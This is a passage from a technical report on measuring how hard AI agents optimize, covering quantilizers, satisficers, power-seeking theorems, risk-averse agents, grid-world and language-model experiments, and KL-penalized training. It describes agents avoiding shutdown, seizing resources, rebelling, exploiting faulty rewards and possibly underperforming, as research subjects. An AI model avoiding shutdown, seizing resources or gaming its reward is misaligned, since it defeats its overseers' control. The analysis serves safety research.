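The coin-tosser has an MEG of zero, the lowest possible, although it switches on a maximizer half the time. The quantilizer almost never switches one on, yet its MEG is within a thousandth of a bit of the maximum because it reliably presses the button with the *lower* expected utility. The sign adjustment that MacDermott and colleagues suggest would distinguish the quantilizer from the chooser that always delegates, but the coin-tosser would still score zero.

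We could also calculate MEG for the ten later choices. The maximizer would score 100 bits, but this score measures its own behaviour, not that of the chooser that switched it on. To hold the chooser responsible, an evaluator has to treat the two as one system, much as Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat together with its designers.

The delegation raises the optimization power score in this example because the default excludes the maximizer. If the default is instead a random button press, the ten best actions follow at least half the time, and the same result scores only 1 bit. The outcome-based score is therefore useful here only if the evaluator knows that the second button leads to something the default should exclude. With the largest probability ratio, the evaluator can identify the coin-tosser as dangerous from the decision alone, provided that pressing that button is rare under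 the base distribution.

### Keeping options open

A system can become dangerous without building a maximizer. It might gain resources or avoid being switched off, because either would let it reach more outcomes. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many kinds of decision-maker tend towards such options, including satisficers that pick at random among acceptable outcomes and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

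Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In four of them, a fruit is the best outcome, so a maximizer goes right and survives.

A satisficer with a threshold of 5 that picks at random between the two acceptable outcomes has the same average chance of survival as the maximizer, two thirds. In two of the six orders, death has a utility of 0 and the satisficer is certain to survive. In the other four, death is acceptable and the satisficer has an even chance of surviving.

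A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, a minimizer and a uniformly random chooser also stay alive two thirds of the time on average. Across the six orders, each outcome has each utility equally often. A chooser that considers only the utilities must therefore pick each outcome equally often on average, and two of the three outcomes require staying alive. The maximizer has 1.58 bits of known-utility MEG and the random chooser has zero, but on average they are equally likely to stay alive.

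The general theorem compares a smaller set of outcomes with a larger one. Turner and Tadepalli call a chooser retargetable if, whenever it favours the smaller set, rearranging its utilities can make it favour the larger one. If there are always *n* different rearrangements that do this, and no two starting arrangements lead to the same new one, then at least *n* times as many arrangements make the chooser favour the larger set as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2, but it can be enormous when gaining power makes many more outcomes available. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the share of goals that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

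### When the power results apply

The theorem counts arrangements of utilities but doesn't show how often designers would produce each one, and people don't choose goals by shuffling utilities at random. The retargetability paper acknowledges that its results don't prove anyone will build a system that seeks power over the world, and avoiding a ghost is very different from taking power from humans. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the wider argument that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for many different goals.

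The chooser must also be capable of reaching the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward for items elsewhere. It is too weak to be retargeted towards the rest of the temple. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can be retargeted this way. A system like DQN may appear not to seek power until someone improves its training.

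Randomness makes a chooser safer only if it affects the right choice. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A player that picks a final scene of *Montezuma's Revenge* at random and then navigates there will usually leave the first room, because far more scenes lie outside it than inside it. This player scores zero if we measure MEG over final scenes.

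The symmetry argument does not apply to a quantilizer with a cautious base distribution, because its choices depend on that distribution as well as on the utilities. Suppose there are 1,000 final outcomes, one of which is accepting shutdown. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution avoids shutdown 99.9% of the time, averaged over all rearrangements of the utilities. If the base distribution instead assigns 99% probability to accepting shutdown, a 1/16-quantilizer avoids it at most 16% of the time, whatever its utility function.

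A quantilizer's protection against harmful plans can disappear if people keep rerunning it until it does something useful. Suppose 90% of the plans in the base distribution achieve nothing, 9% are useful and safe, and 1% are useful but seize resources. A 1/16-quantilizer picks a plan that seizes resources at most 16 times as often as the base distribution does, or 16% of the time. If its operators throw away every plan that achieves nothing, plans that seize resources make up 10% of those that remain. Sixteen times 10% is more than 100%, so the bound no longer limits how often the quantilizer picks such a plan.

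### Cautious maximizers

An agent can also be cautious without being mild. The research organisation Forethought, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar of resources is worth less to them than the one before. The suggested utility of having *w* dollars is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where α sets the degree of risk aversion. With α = 0.01, the agent prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average.

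Forethought wants such agents because people could afford to pay them not to rebel. Suppose one of these agents expects a rebellion to have a 50% chance of winning it vast wealth and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it also sees a 51% chance that humans would honour a promise of payment, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An agent that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe's resources. The method fails if the agent thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to be paid, which Forethought accepts may be true of extremely powerful systems.

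This agent is a maximizer, but it scores high on only one of the two measures. When it takes the $40, its known-utility MEG is 1 bit, the highest possible score for two options. Its optimization power is only 0.42 bits if the default is to pick an option at random. An agent that takes the gamble averages 1 bit, and one that chooses at random averages 0.71. Both the maximizer and the gambler rank $100 above $40 and $40 above nothing, so their different attitudes to risk don't affect how optimization power scores each outcome. A perfect maximizer of a cautious utility function can therefore score lower than an agent that chooses at random.

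The agent's caution may not show in small choices. With α = 0.000001, it is almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so an observer would think it barely minded risk. Yet in the rebellion example, it would accept about $3.94 million instead of a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

Risk aversion of this kind may last better than a satisficer's or a quantilizer's rule. It doesn't weaken as the agent gets richer, and Forethought expects it to be stable when the agent reflects on its own preferences. This is plausible because an agent that maximizes a cautious utility function has a reason to build successors that maximize the same function, since any other successor would probably serve it less well.

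But such an agent has no stopping point. *Soft optimizer* describes an AI system with a utility of 1 if at least one car is painted pink and 0 otherwise. If turning all the matter it can reach into pink cars makes success even slightly more certain, doing so maximizes its expected utility. Similarly, a risk-averse agent has a reason to take control of the payer's bank account if that raises its chance of being paid from 51% to 99%.

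## Experiments with artificial agents in small environments

The scores so far in this report came from problems we could work out by hand. Researchers have also computed behavioral scores for simple programs moving around a grid, and others have tested whether choosing at random protects a program from a faulty reward. These two lines of work overlap little, and none of the four papers described here calculates optimization power or scores a quantilizer on MEG. But the papers show how the scores respond to noise and to easier goals, and one reports enough figures for us to work out how a mild optimizer would have compared.

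### Random moves beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. At each step, the agent gains 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. On 30% of moves, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended.

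One experiment scored noisy maximizers that acted at random a fraction ε of the time. Known-utility MEG used the environment's reward as the utility function. For unknown-utility MEG, a small neural network represented possible utility functions over the squares, and a computer searched for the one that best predicted the agent's moves. The scores are in nats and cover a whole episode.

| ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
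|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-utility MEG | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Unknown-utility MEG | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Known-utility MEG depends only on the agent's expected reward, which random moves beside a cliff greatly reduce. At ε = 0.1, the agent makes the best move at least nine times in ten, but its few bad moves lose so much reward that a far more random policy could earn the same amount. Its score is therefore only 2.4 nats. At ε = 0.5, the agent still makes the best move at least half the time, but an evaluator who saw only its score of 0.20 might think it was almost aimless.

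Unknown-utility MEG is about eleven times higher at ε = 0.1, because the search can include utility functions that fit the agent's mistakes as well as its successes. The 6.2% noisy maximizer in our 1,024-action problem showed the same pattern.

The known-utility score rises slightly at the end of the row, although the agent makes more mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues do not comment on this, but it makes sense if the agent has four moves and a mistake always means taking one of the other three. The agent would then move uniformly at random at ε = 0.75. At ε = 0.9 it would take its best move only 10% of the time, so it would probably do worse than chance, and MEG also increases when an agent reliably does badly.

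### Bigger goals, lower scores

In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier instead of making the agent worse. They extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four squares along the top row and right-hand column, and scored an optimal agent for each size.

| Length of goal region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-utility MEG | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
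| Unknown-utility MEG | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

(The paper leaves its settings to the published code, and the two experiments may have run for different numbers of steps, so the scores in this table are not comparable with those in the previous one.)

All four agents are maximizers, and each gets the highest expected reward available to it. Their known-utility scores differ because ties for the best move lower the highest possible MEG, and a larger goal region can create more ties. For example, an agent already inside the region may lose no reward by moving from one goal square to another.

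A satisficer's low threshold also lowers known-utility MEG. Suppose an agent could go straight to any one of 40 squares, and all that matters is whether the square is acceptable. If only one square is acceptable, an agent that always picks it has a known-utility MEG of log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. If four are acceptable, an agent that always picks one of them scores log₂(40/4), or 3.32 bits. The score is the same whether the designer chose an easy goal or a satisficer set itself a low threshold. So a drop in known-utility MEG may mean only that the task has become easier, not that the agent is maximizing less.

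The small rise from 16.8 to 18.9 nats doesn't fit this pattern, and MacDermott and colleagues do not explain it. It might occur because a larger goal can also remove ties between routes. If the only goal square lies diagonally across an open grid, several routes are equally short, but if the goal grows until part of it lies straight ahead, one route becomes the shortest.

Unknown-utility MEG stays between 32 and 36 nats because the agents always head for the nearest part of the goal. A utility function that rewards only that part predicts their moves well, however large the official goal is. A satisficer that always chose the same acceptable square would score high for the same reason. In the 40-square example, it would score 5.32 bits, while one that picked at random among the four acceptable squares would score 3.32 bits.

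The search can also fall short, as it did for the smallest goal. If the network can represent the true reward, unknown-utility MEG should be at least as high as the known-utility score. But in a grid of 40 squares, the search found an average of only 34.3 nats over several runs, while the true reward gives 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues expect that computing MEG may be intractable in much larger environments, where nobody would know the true reward and so nobody could notice the shortfall.

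### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) asks whether a system is better described as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which simply responds to its inputs. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. A program that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, even if it works by reacting to each position. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

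The test gives the device and agent descriptions of a system a prior probability of one half each, then updates on the system's behaviour with Bayes' rule. Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, with some probability for each possible response. Under the agent description, it heads for one of the balloons by the fastest route, but makes some other move with probability ε. The test averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so ε doesn't have to be known in advance.

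When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test identified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the fastest route took 36, and the odds were about 98,000 to 1. They were higher because the longer run provided more evidence and the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. The odds therefore measure how sure we can be that the system has one of the goals, not how hard it pursues that goal. A mild optimizer that took a slow route could get higher odds of being an agent than a maximizer.

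A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps fitted neither description, and a uniform guess would have predicted its moves better than either one. The test has no third option, so it assigned a 92% probability to the device description.

### How the test treats deliberate randomness

Suppose there are four possible moves at every step and exactly one of them is best. If an agent makes *m* moves that are not the best in a run of T steps, the test gives its moves the probability

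(1/3)ᵐ × m!(T − m)! ÷ (T + 1)!

This score depends only on how often the agent took the best move, not on whether the other moves were disastrous or nearly as good, or whether the agent chose them deliberately. Known-utility MEG does distinguish small losses from large ones.

The difference is large for a mild optimizer, which seldom takes the best action but usually takes a good one. To show this, we replace the Boltzmann policies in MEG with the noisy maximizers that Orseau and colleagues use, and rescore some of the choosers from the 1,024-action problem. The scores are in bits.

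| Chooser | With Boltzmann policies | With noisy maximizers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10 | 10 |
| Noisy maximizer, random 6.2% of the time | 3.56 | 9.05 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1/16 | 3.56 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-16 | 2.64 | 0.04 |
| Satisficer, takes the 64th best | 2.57 | 0.001 |

The quantilizer takes the best action only once in 64 choices. The noisy maximizer that fits it best therefore chooses at random among the other 1,023 actions 98% of the time, which is hardly better than a uniform guess. This version of the score distinguishes the quantilizer from the dangerous noisy maximizer that tied with it before, but it gives the quantilizer the same score as best-of-16, a weak optimizer, and only a slightly higher score than a random chooser.

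If these choosers faced the same problem repeatedly, the full test would soon classify the quantilizer as a device, even though it has a goal and ranks all 1,024 actions by it. This is because modeling it as a device that draws from a fixed list of 64 actions predicts its choices far better than modeling it as an agent that errs 98% of the time.

The verdict can change when the observer considers a wider range of agents. In one experiment by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. Modelling the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this run much worse than modelling it as a device. Once the agent model allowed occasional changes of goal, it predicted the run much better than the device model. An evaluator who suspected quantilization could add quantilizers with various values of *q* to the list of possible agents.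 The test could then recognize a quantilizer's pattern of choices, although a weak optimizer with exactly the same policy would fit those choices just as well.

The test's result would be very different for a system that chose a destination at random and then went straight there. Each run would look like a maximizer's with a different balloon as the goal. An evaluator would have to watch many runs to discover that the system was randomizing.

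### Imitating the best players

Carey tested whether mild agents are safer, which neither of the papers above tested. The quantilizers' base distribution came from recordings of people playing three games. In each game, the program's reward differed from the performance the designer wanted.

| Game | Reward given to the program | Performance wanted | Recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish line quickly | 901 |
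| Hopper | Average forward lean | Keep going and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey trained a reinforcement learning agent on the given reward in each game, and all three agents exploited it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. The hopping robot leaned forward and fell over. The pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

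To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded episodes by the given reward, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The values of *q* ranged from 0.5 to 0.01. Another network imitated all the recordings and served as a second comparison.

In all three games, the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than the reinforcement learning agents did. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but those with larger values of *q* hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but for imitation this is true only in Hopper.

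The results also did not match the theory, which favored Video Pinball because it is the only one of the games where the hidden part of the reward can only be a loss, and so the only one where a quantilizer has a useful guarantee. Carey points out that these quantilizers learned from a sample of human play rather than the full base distribution, and that the networks only approximate the quantilizer rule. The samples were also very small at the strictest setting, where the top 1% of the recordings is about 38 episodes in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

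Imitation by a neural network can also break the bound on the largest probability ratio. A true quantilizer would pick one of the best recorded episodes and reproduce all of it. The network instead learns which move to make in each situation, so it can combine moves from different episodes into a sequence that no player produced. In Hopper, the network predicted whether a player would push each of three joints backwards, forwards or not at all, and the robot made the average of the predicted movements instead of drawing one at random. If players pushed a joint backwards half the time and forwards the other half, the robot would keep it still. The quantilizer that performed best in these experiments was therefore the one that followed the definition least closely, so its success is little evidence about Taylor's guarantee.

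### One false tile

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* tests randomizing more cleanly, in a grid of 25 tiles. One false tile displays a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles are worth 0.1 each. The goal and empty tiles display their true rewards. The agent can stay on any tile indefinitely.

The experiment compared three kinds of agent. A Q-learning agent estimated the long-run value of each move and took the best one, but moved at random 10% of the time. A softmax agent applied a Boltzmann policy to similar estimates. The random satisficer described earlier settled on a random tile among those that displayed at least δ. Each figure below is the average reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps.

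| Agent | True reward, 1 goal tile | True reward, 2 goal tiles | True reward, 4 goal tiles | Displayed reward, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.924 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 | 0.657 |
| Random satisficer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 | 0.918 |
| Random satisficer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 | 0.926 |
| Random satisficer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 | 0.915 |

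With four goal tiles, the random satisficers earned about 70 to 80 times as much true reward as Q-learning. Five tiles display at least δ and four of them are genuine, so by the definition the satisficer should average 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72, which is close to all three results. With two goal tiles it should average 0.60, which also roughly matches the results.

The results for a single goal tile don't fit the satisficer's stated rule. Under that rule, the satisficer should have settled on the goal half the time and averaged 0.45. The threshold δ should have made no difference, because all three values admit the same two tiles. Yet the average fell from 0.378 to 0.049 as δ rose, which is far too large a gap to be chance with 100 runs. Something other than the stated rule must have affected those runs, but the paper doesn't explain the drop.

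Rewards also vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. A satisficer that settles on the false tile stays there for the rest of the run and earns almost nothing, while one that settles on a goal tile earns nearly 0.9. Randomizing makes settling on the false tile less likely, but when it happens, the agent does as badly as a maximizer.

The Q-learning and softmax agents also randomize, but over single moves rather than destinations. The paper's example is a world with two states, which we can picture as two rooms with the same hundred buttons in each. One button leads to the room that is worth 0.99, and the other 99 lead to the room that displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. A noisy maximizer deliberately presses one of the 99, and when it slips, it nearly always presses another of them. A random satisficer that chooses between the two rooms ends up in the good one half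 the time. Randomizing over rooms helps only because false rewards tend to be where a maximizer will go. According to the paper, randomizing would achieve nothing if false rewards were scattered at random.

### Scoring the agents afterwards

With four goal tiles, Q-learning averaged 0.924 displayed reward in the table, and the satisficer with δ = 0.5 averaged 0.926. If the utility function is the displayed reward, the two agents get almost the same known-utility MEG score, although one earned over 70 times as much true reward as the other. Q-learning lost some displayed reward through its random moves, and the satisficer lost about as much by accepting 0.9 instead of 1. This is the same kind of tie as the one between the quantilizer and the 6.2% noisy maximizer, but it comes from agents that were actually run.

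The softmax agent spent most of its time on the false tile and earned about a sixth of the satisficer's true reward. Yet it would look milder than either of the other two agents, because its displayed reward was only 0.657. An evaluator who took low MEG as a sign of safety would therefore choose the wrong agent.

The comparison is more useful if we record only the tile where each agent settles. If we ignore its random moves, Q-learning always settles on the false tile. This makes that tile 25 times as likely as it would be under a uniform choice, and gives Q-learning an unknown-utility MEG of log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. The random satisficer chooses evenly among five tiles, including the false one, so each is 5 times as likely as under a uniform choice, and its MEG is 2.32 bits. It settles on the false tile 20% of the time, compared with 4% for a uniform choice.

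The same satisficer scores worse in a grid with a single goal tile. It should choose between only two tiles there, which gives it 3.64 bits, a largest ratio of 12.5 and an even chance of settling on the false tile. Its mildness depends on how many acceptable tiles the grid contains, so an evaluator who scored it only in the grid with four goal tiles would underestimate the risk in the grid with one.

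## Evidence from language models

An experimenter can calculate the best possible behaviour in a small grid and compare an agent's behaviour with it. A language model is harder to judge because nobody knows in advance how well it could do. A model that falls short of the best result may be optimizing only mildly, as a satisficer or quantilizer does, or may be unable to do better.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing each model with what its own capabilities would allow. Their score is

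goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

A model that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0. A negative score means the model did worse than random choice, and a score above 1 means the evaluator underestimated the model's capabilities.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If the model measures too imprecisely to average more than 17 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random picking out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75. A weaker model that also averages 16.5 cm scores 1 if that is the best it can do.

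### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues set four tasks with three, four or five blocks:

- **Information Gathering** is the two-block tower. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
- **Cognitive Effort** gives the model the heights and asks it to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
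- **Plan and Execute** also requires the model to build the two towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and 20% of the replies from the environment include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined** is the same as Plan and Execute, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

The researchers estimated a model's capabilities by testing it separately on parts of these tasks, such as estimating the height of one block or building two specified towers. They then simulated how the model would perform on the full task if it did each part as well as it had in these tests. For Information Gathering, the simulation added the model's errors from estimating single blocks to the true heights, then picked the two blocks that looked tallest. The researchers used the average over 10,000 repetitions as the performance expected if the model fully used its capabilities.

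The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and Combined, though the margin of error was too wide to be certain. Most of the other models fell clearly short on some tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so they scored lower.

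Much of the shortfall came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it built the towers without doing so, and they were not the best possible.

Measuring less can be sensible. In an Information Gathering run, the same model measured four blocks once each, measured only the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the best tower. But most models that took fewer measurements built worse towers. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain this either. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models usually did better than on the full task.

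### What a mild optimizer would score

We can calculate this score for the choosers in the 1,024-action problem. Best-of-16 can examine only sixteen actions, so its best possible average rank is 60.7. We assume the other choosers could find the best action every time.

| Chooser | Average rank | Best average rank it could reach | Capability-relative score | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
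| Maximizer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Best-of-16 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 1 | 15.9 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1/16 | 32.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 16 |
| Noisy maximizer, random 6.2% of the time | 32.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 961 |
| Satisficer, takes the 64th best | 64 | 1 | 0.88 | 1,024 |
| Noisy maximizer, random 54% of the time | 277 | 1 | 0.46 | 471.5 |

Unlike MEG, the score separates the weak optimizer, best-of-16, from the mild one, the quantilizer. Best-of-16 gets a worse average rank but scores 1 because it does as well as it can, while the quantilizer scores below 1 because it could do better.

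However, a careless chooser could too. For given capabilities, the score depends only on the chooser's expected utility, so the quantilizer still ties with the 6.2% noisy maximizer, even though the maximizer's largest ratio is 60 times the quantilizer's. Another dangerous chooser has the lowest score in the table.

A model also scores below 1 if it can do each part of the task but misunderstands how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the models' logs and found that this was rarely the problem, although they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

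A mild model could even score 1 if it were also mild in the capability tests. Suppose a model always stops after three measurements because that meets its threshold for accuracy. For an 8 cm block, averaging three readings gives a typical error of 0.46 cm, compared with 0.25 cm for ten. The evaluator would conclude that the model cannot measure more precisely, and then that it fully uses this limited ability on the larger task. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. This assumption fits their results but would not hold for a model that was equally mild in both.

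The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be maximizing a mixture of accuracy and speed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a capability-relative score could, in theory, allow for systems that cannot reach a goal, but the score becomes unreliable when a model can barely beat random choice, because the denominator is close to zero.

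### Effort that depends on the prompt

Everitt and colleagues also varied the prompts they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Its performance improved when they told it to "really go for it" and worsened when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouraging prompt, it performed far below what its capabilities allowed.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in five models, the newest of which are about as recent as those in the block experiments. Prompts that called a task meaningless or futile consistently made the answers shorter and worse. Threats, appeals to purpose and offers of rewards helped some models but not others. The models also rated their own motivation for each task from 0 to 100, and these ratings correlated with the overall quality of their work, as judged by another language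 model, at 0.33 to 0.41.

A model's shortfall isn't a dependable safety margin if one sentence in a prompt can change its size. Encouragement from a user would not change a quantilizer's *q*.

### Why newer models fall short

More recent evaluations don't use the capability-relative score, but several compare what a model could have done with what it did. *AlgoWorlds* (2026) tests whether agents can use tools to find the best solution to an optimization problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found it 38.61% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 38.19%. Every model gathered enough information to identify the best solution more often than it found it. This gap could mean that the models didn't fully use their capabilities, or that they weren't able to work out the best solution from the information they had. The benchmark doesn't show which, because it checks only whether the information was sufficient.

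*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also attributes a similar gap to weakness. Reasoning models often wrote that they intended to explore new options, but these statements had no detectable correlation with how novel or rare their choices were. The correlations became positive when the researchers gave the models a tool that estimated uncertainty, which suggests that the models had lacked the means to do what they intended.

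In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In over 90% of attempts on another benchmark, AppWorld, they saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to recognize useful information that they didn't expect. However, the percentages alone don't show whether the agents deliberately avoided the solutions, because an agent that recognized a solution and thought using it would be cheating could produce the same results.

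Persistence is just as hard to interpret. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents on long tasks and sometimes blocks routes, but always leaves at least one open. GPT-5.4 had a surrender rate of 80.6% when routes were blocked. Gemini-3.5-Flash usually kept searching until it could search no further, which accounted for 90.8% of its failures when no routes were blocked. An evaluator who measured goal-directedness by persistence would rate Gemini higher, although neither model reached the goal in these runs. Giving up on a solvable task isn't satisficing, because the model hasn't found anything acceptable.

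Distraction is another possible cause. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, in grid mazes. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it always got the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. A score based only on wasted moves would make this distracted agent look slightly milder.

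An evaluator may overlook a dangerous model if it seems mild only because it lacks capability. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks where pursuing the goal was unsafe or made no sense. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, appeared fairly safe because they completed the undesirable actions only 21.1% and 17.7% of the time. But they showed an intention to pursue the goal anyway in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases. They failed mostly because they couldn't carry out their plans, and a more capable model with the same intentions would complete the undesirable actions more often.

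### Best-of-n in practice

None of these models were designed to be mild optimizers. Best-of-*n* is the closest thing to a quantilizer in common use. It draws responses from a base language model and scores them with a reward model, which is usually a second model trained to predict human ratings.

The KL divergence of best-of-*n* from its base model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, and its largest probability ratio is at most *n*. Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL formula overstates the true value by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ if no response has a base probability above δ. With sixteen draws and no response likelier than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long responses, because any particular one is very improbable.

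For best-of-*n* sampling, the logarithm of the largest ratio exceeds the KL divergence by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is always less than 1 nat. A low KL divergence is therefore good evidence that the largest ratio is also low, provided the evaluator knows that the responses came from best-of-*n*.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers more often change the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it to increase

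average reward − λ × (KL divergence from the base model),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective gives response *a* a probability proportional to P(a)·exp(U(a)/λ), where P is the base model and U is the reward. This is a Boltzmann policy that starts from the base model instead of uniform choice, with β = 1/λ.

This policy has no fixed limit on the largest probability ratio, unlike a quantilizer or best-of-*n*. If one response's reward exceeds another's by 20λ, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

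The KL penalty does little to stop training from making a rare response much more likely if the response remains uncommon, because KL divergence weights each response's log probability ratio by how often the trained model gives that response. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to 1%. The probability ratio is 10 million, and its natural logarithm is 16.1, but that logarithm is weighted by only 1%. The total divergence is 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 has a higher divergence, 0.19 nats, but makes no response more than twice as likely.

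### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can exploit this weakness to gain unlimited reward. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error in the reward model. The result requires the reward to have a heavy tail under the base model, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given reward falls more slowly than any exponential as that reward increases. X can give the reward a heavy tail even if V does not have one.

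The proof takes all responses with a reward above some threshold *t* and raises their total probability to *c*/*t*, for a constant *c*. Because each of these responses has a reward above *t*, the average reward rises by at least about *c*, however large *t* is. As *t* grows, the KL divergence falls towards zero.

Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/t³ and *c* = 10. To keep the example simple, we count only the error and ignore the true utility.

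| Threshold *t* | Base probability of exceeding it | Probability after training | Probability ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 10 million | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 1 billion | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 10 trillion | 0.0003 |

Average reward rises by about 15 units in every row. The last model looks almost identical to the base model when measured by divergence, although it has the highest ratio.

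If true utility has a light tail, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, it cannot improve much when the divergence is this small. Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The light-tail assumption also rules out rare but enormous losses. Without it, the outcome could be worse than the name suggests, because a disaster that the base model would cause once in a billion responses could become 10 million times as likely.

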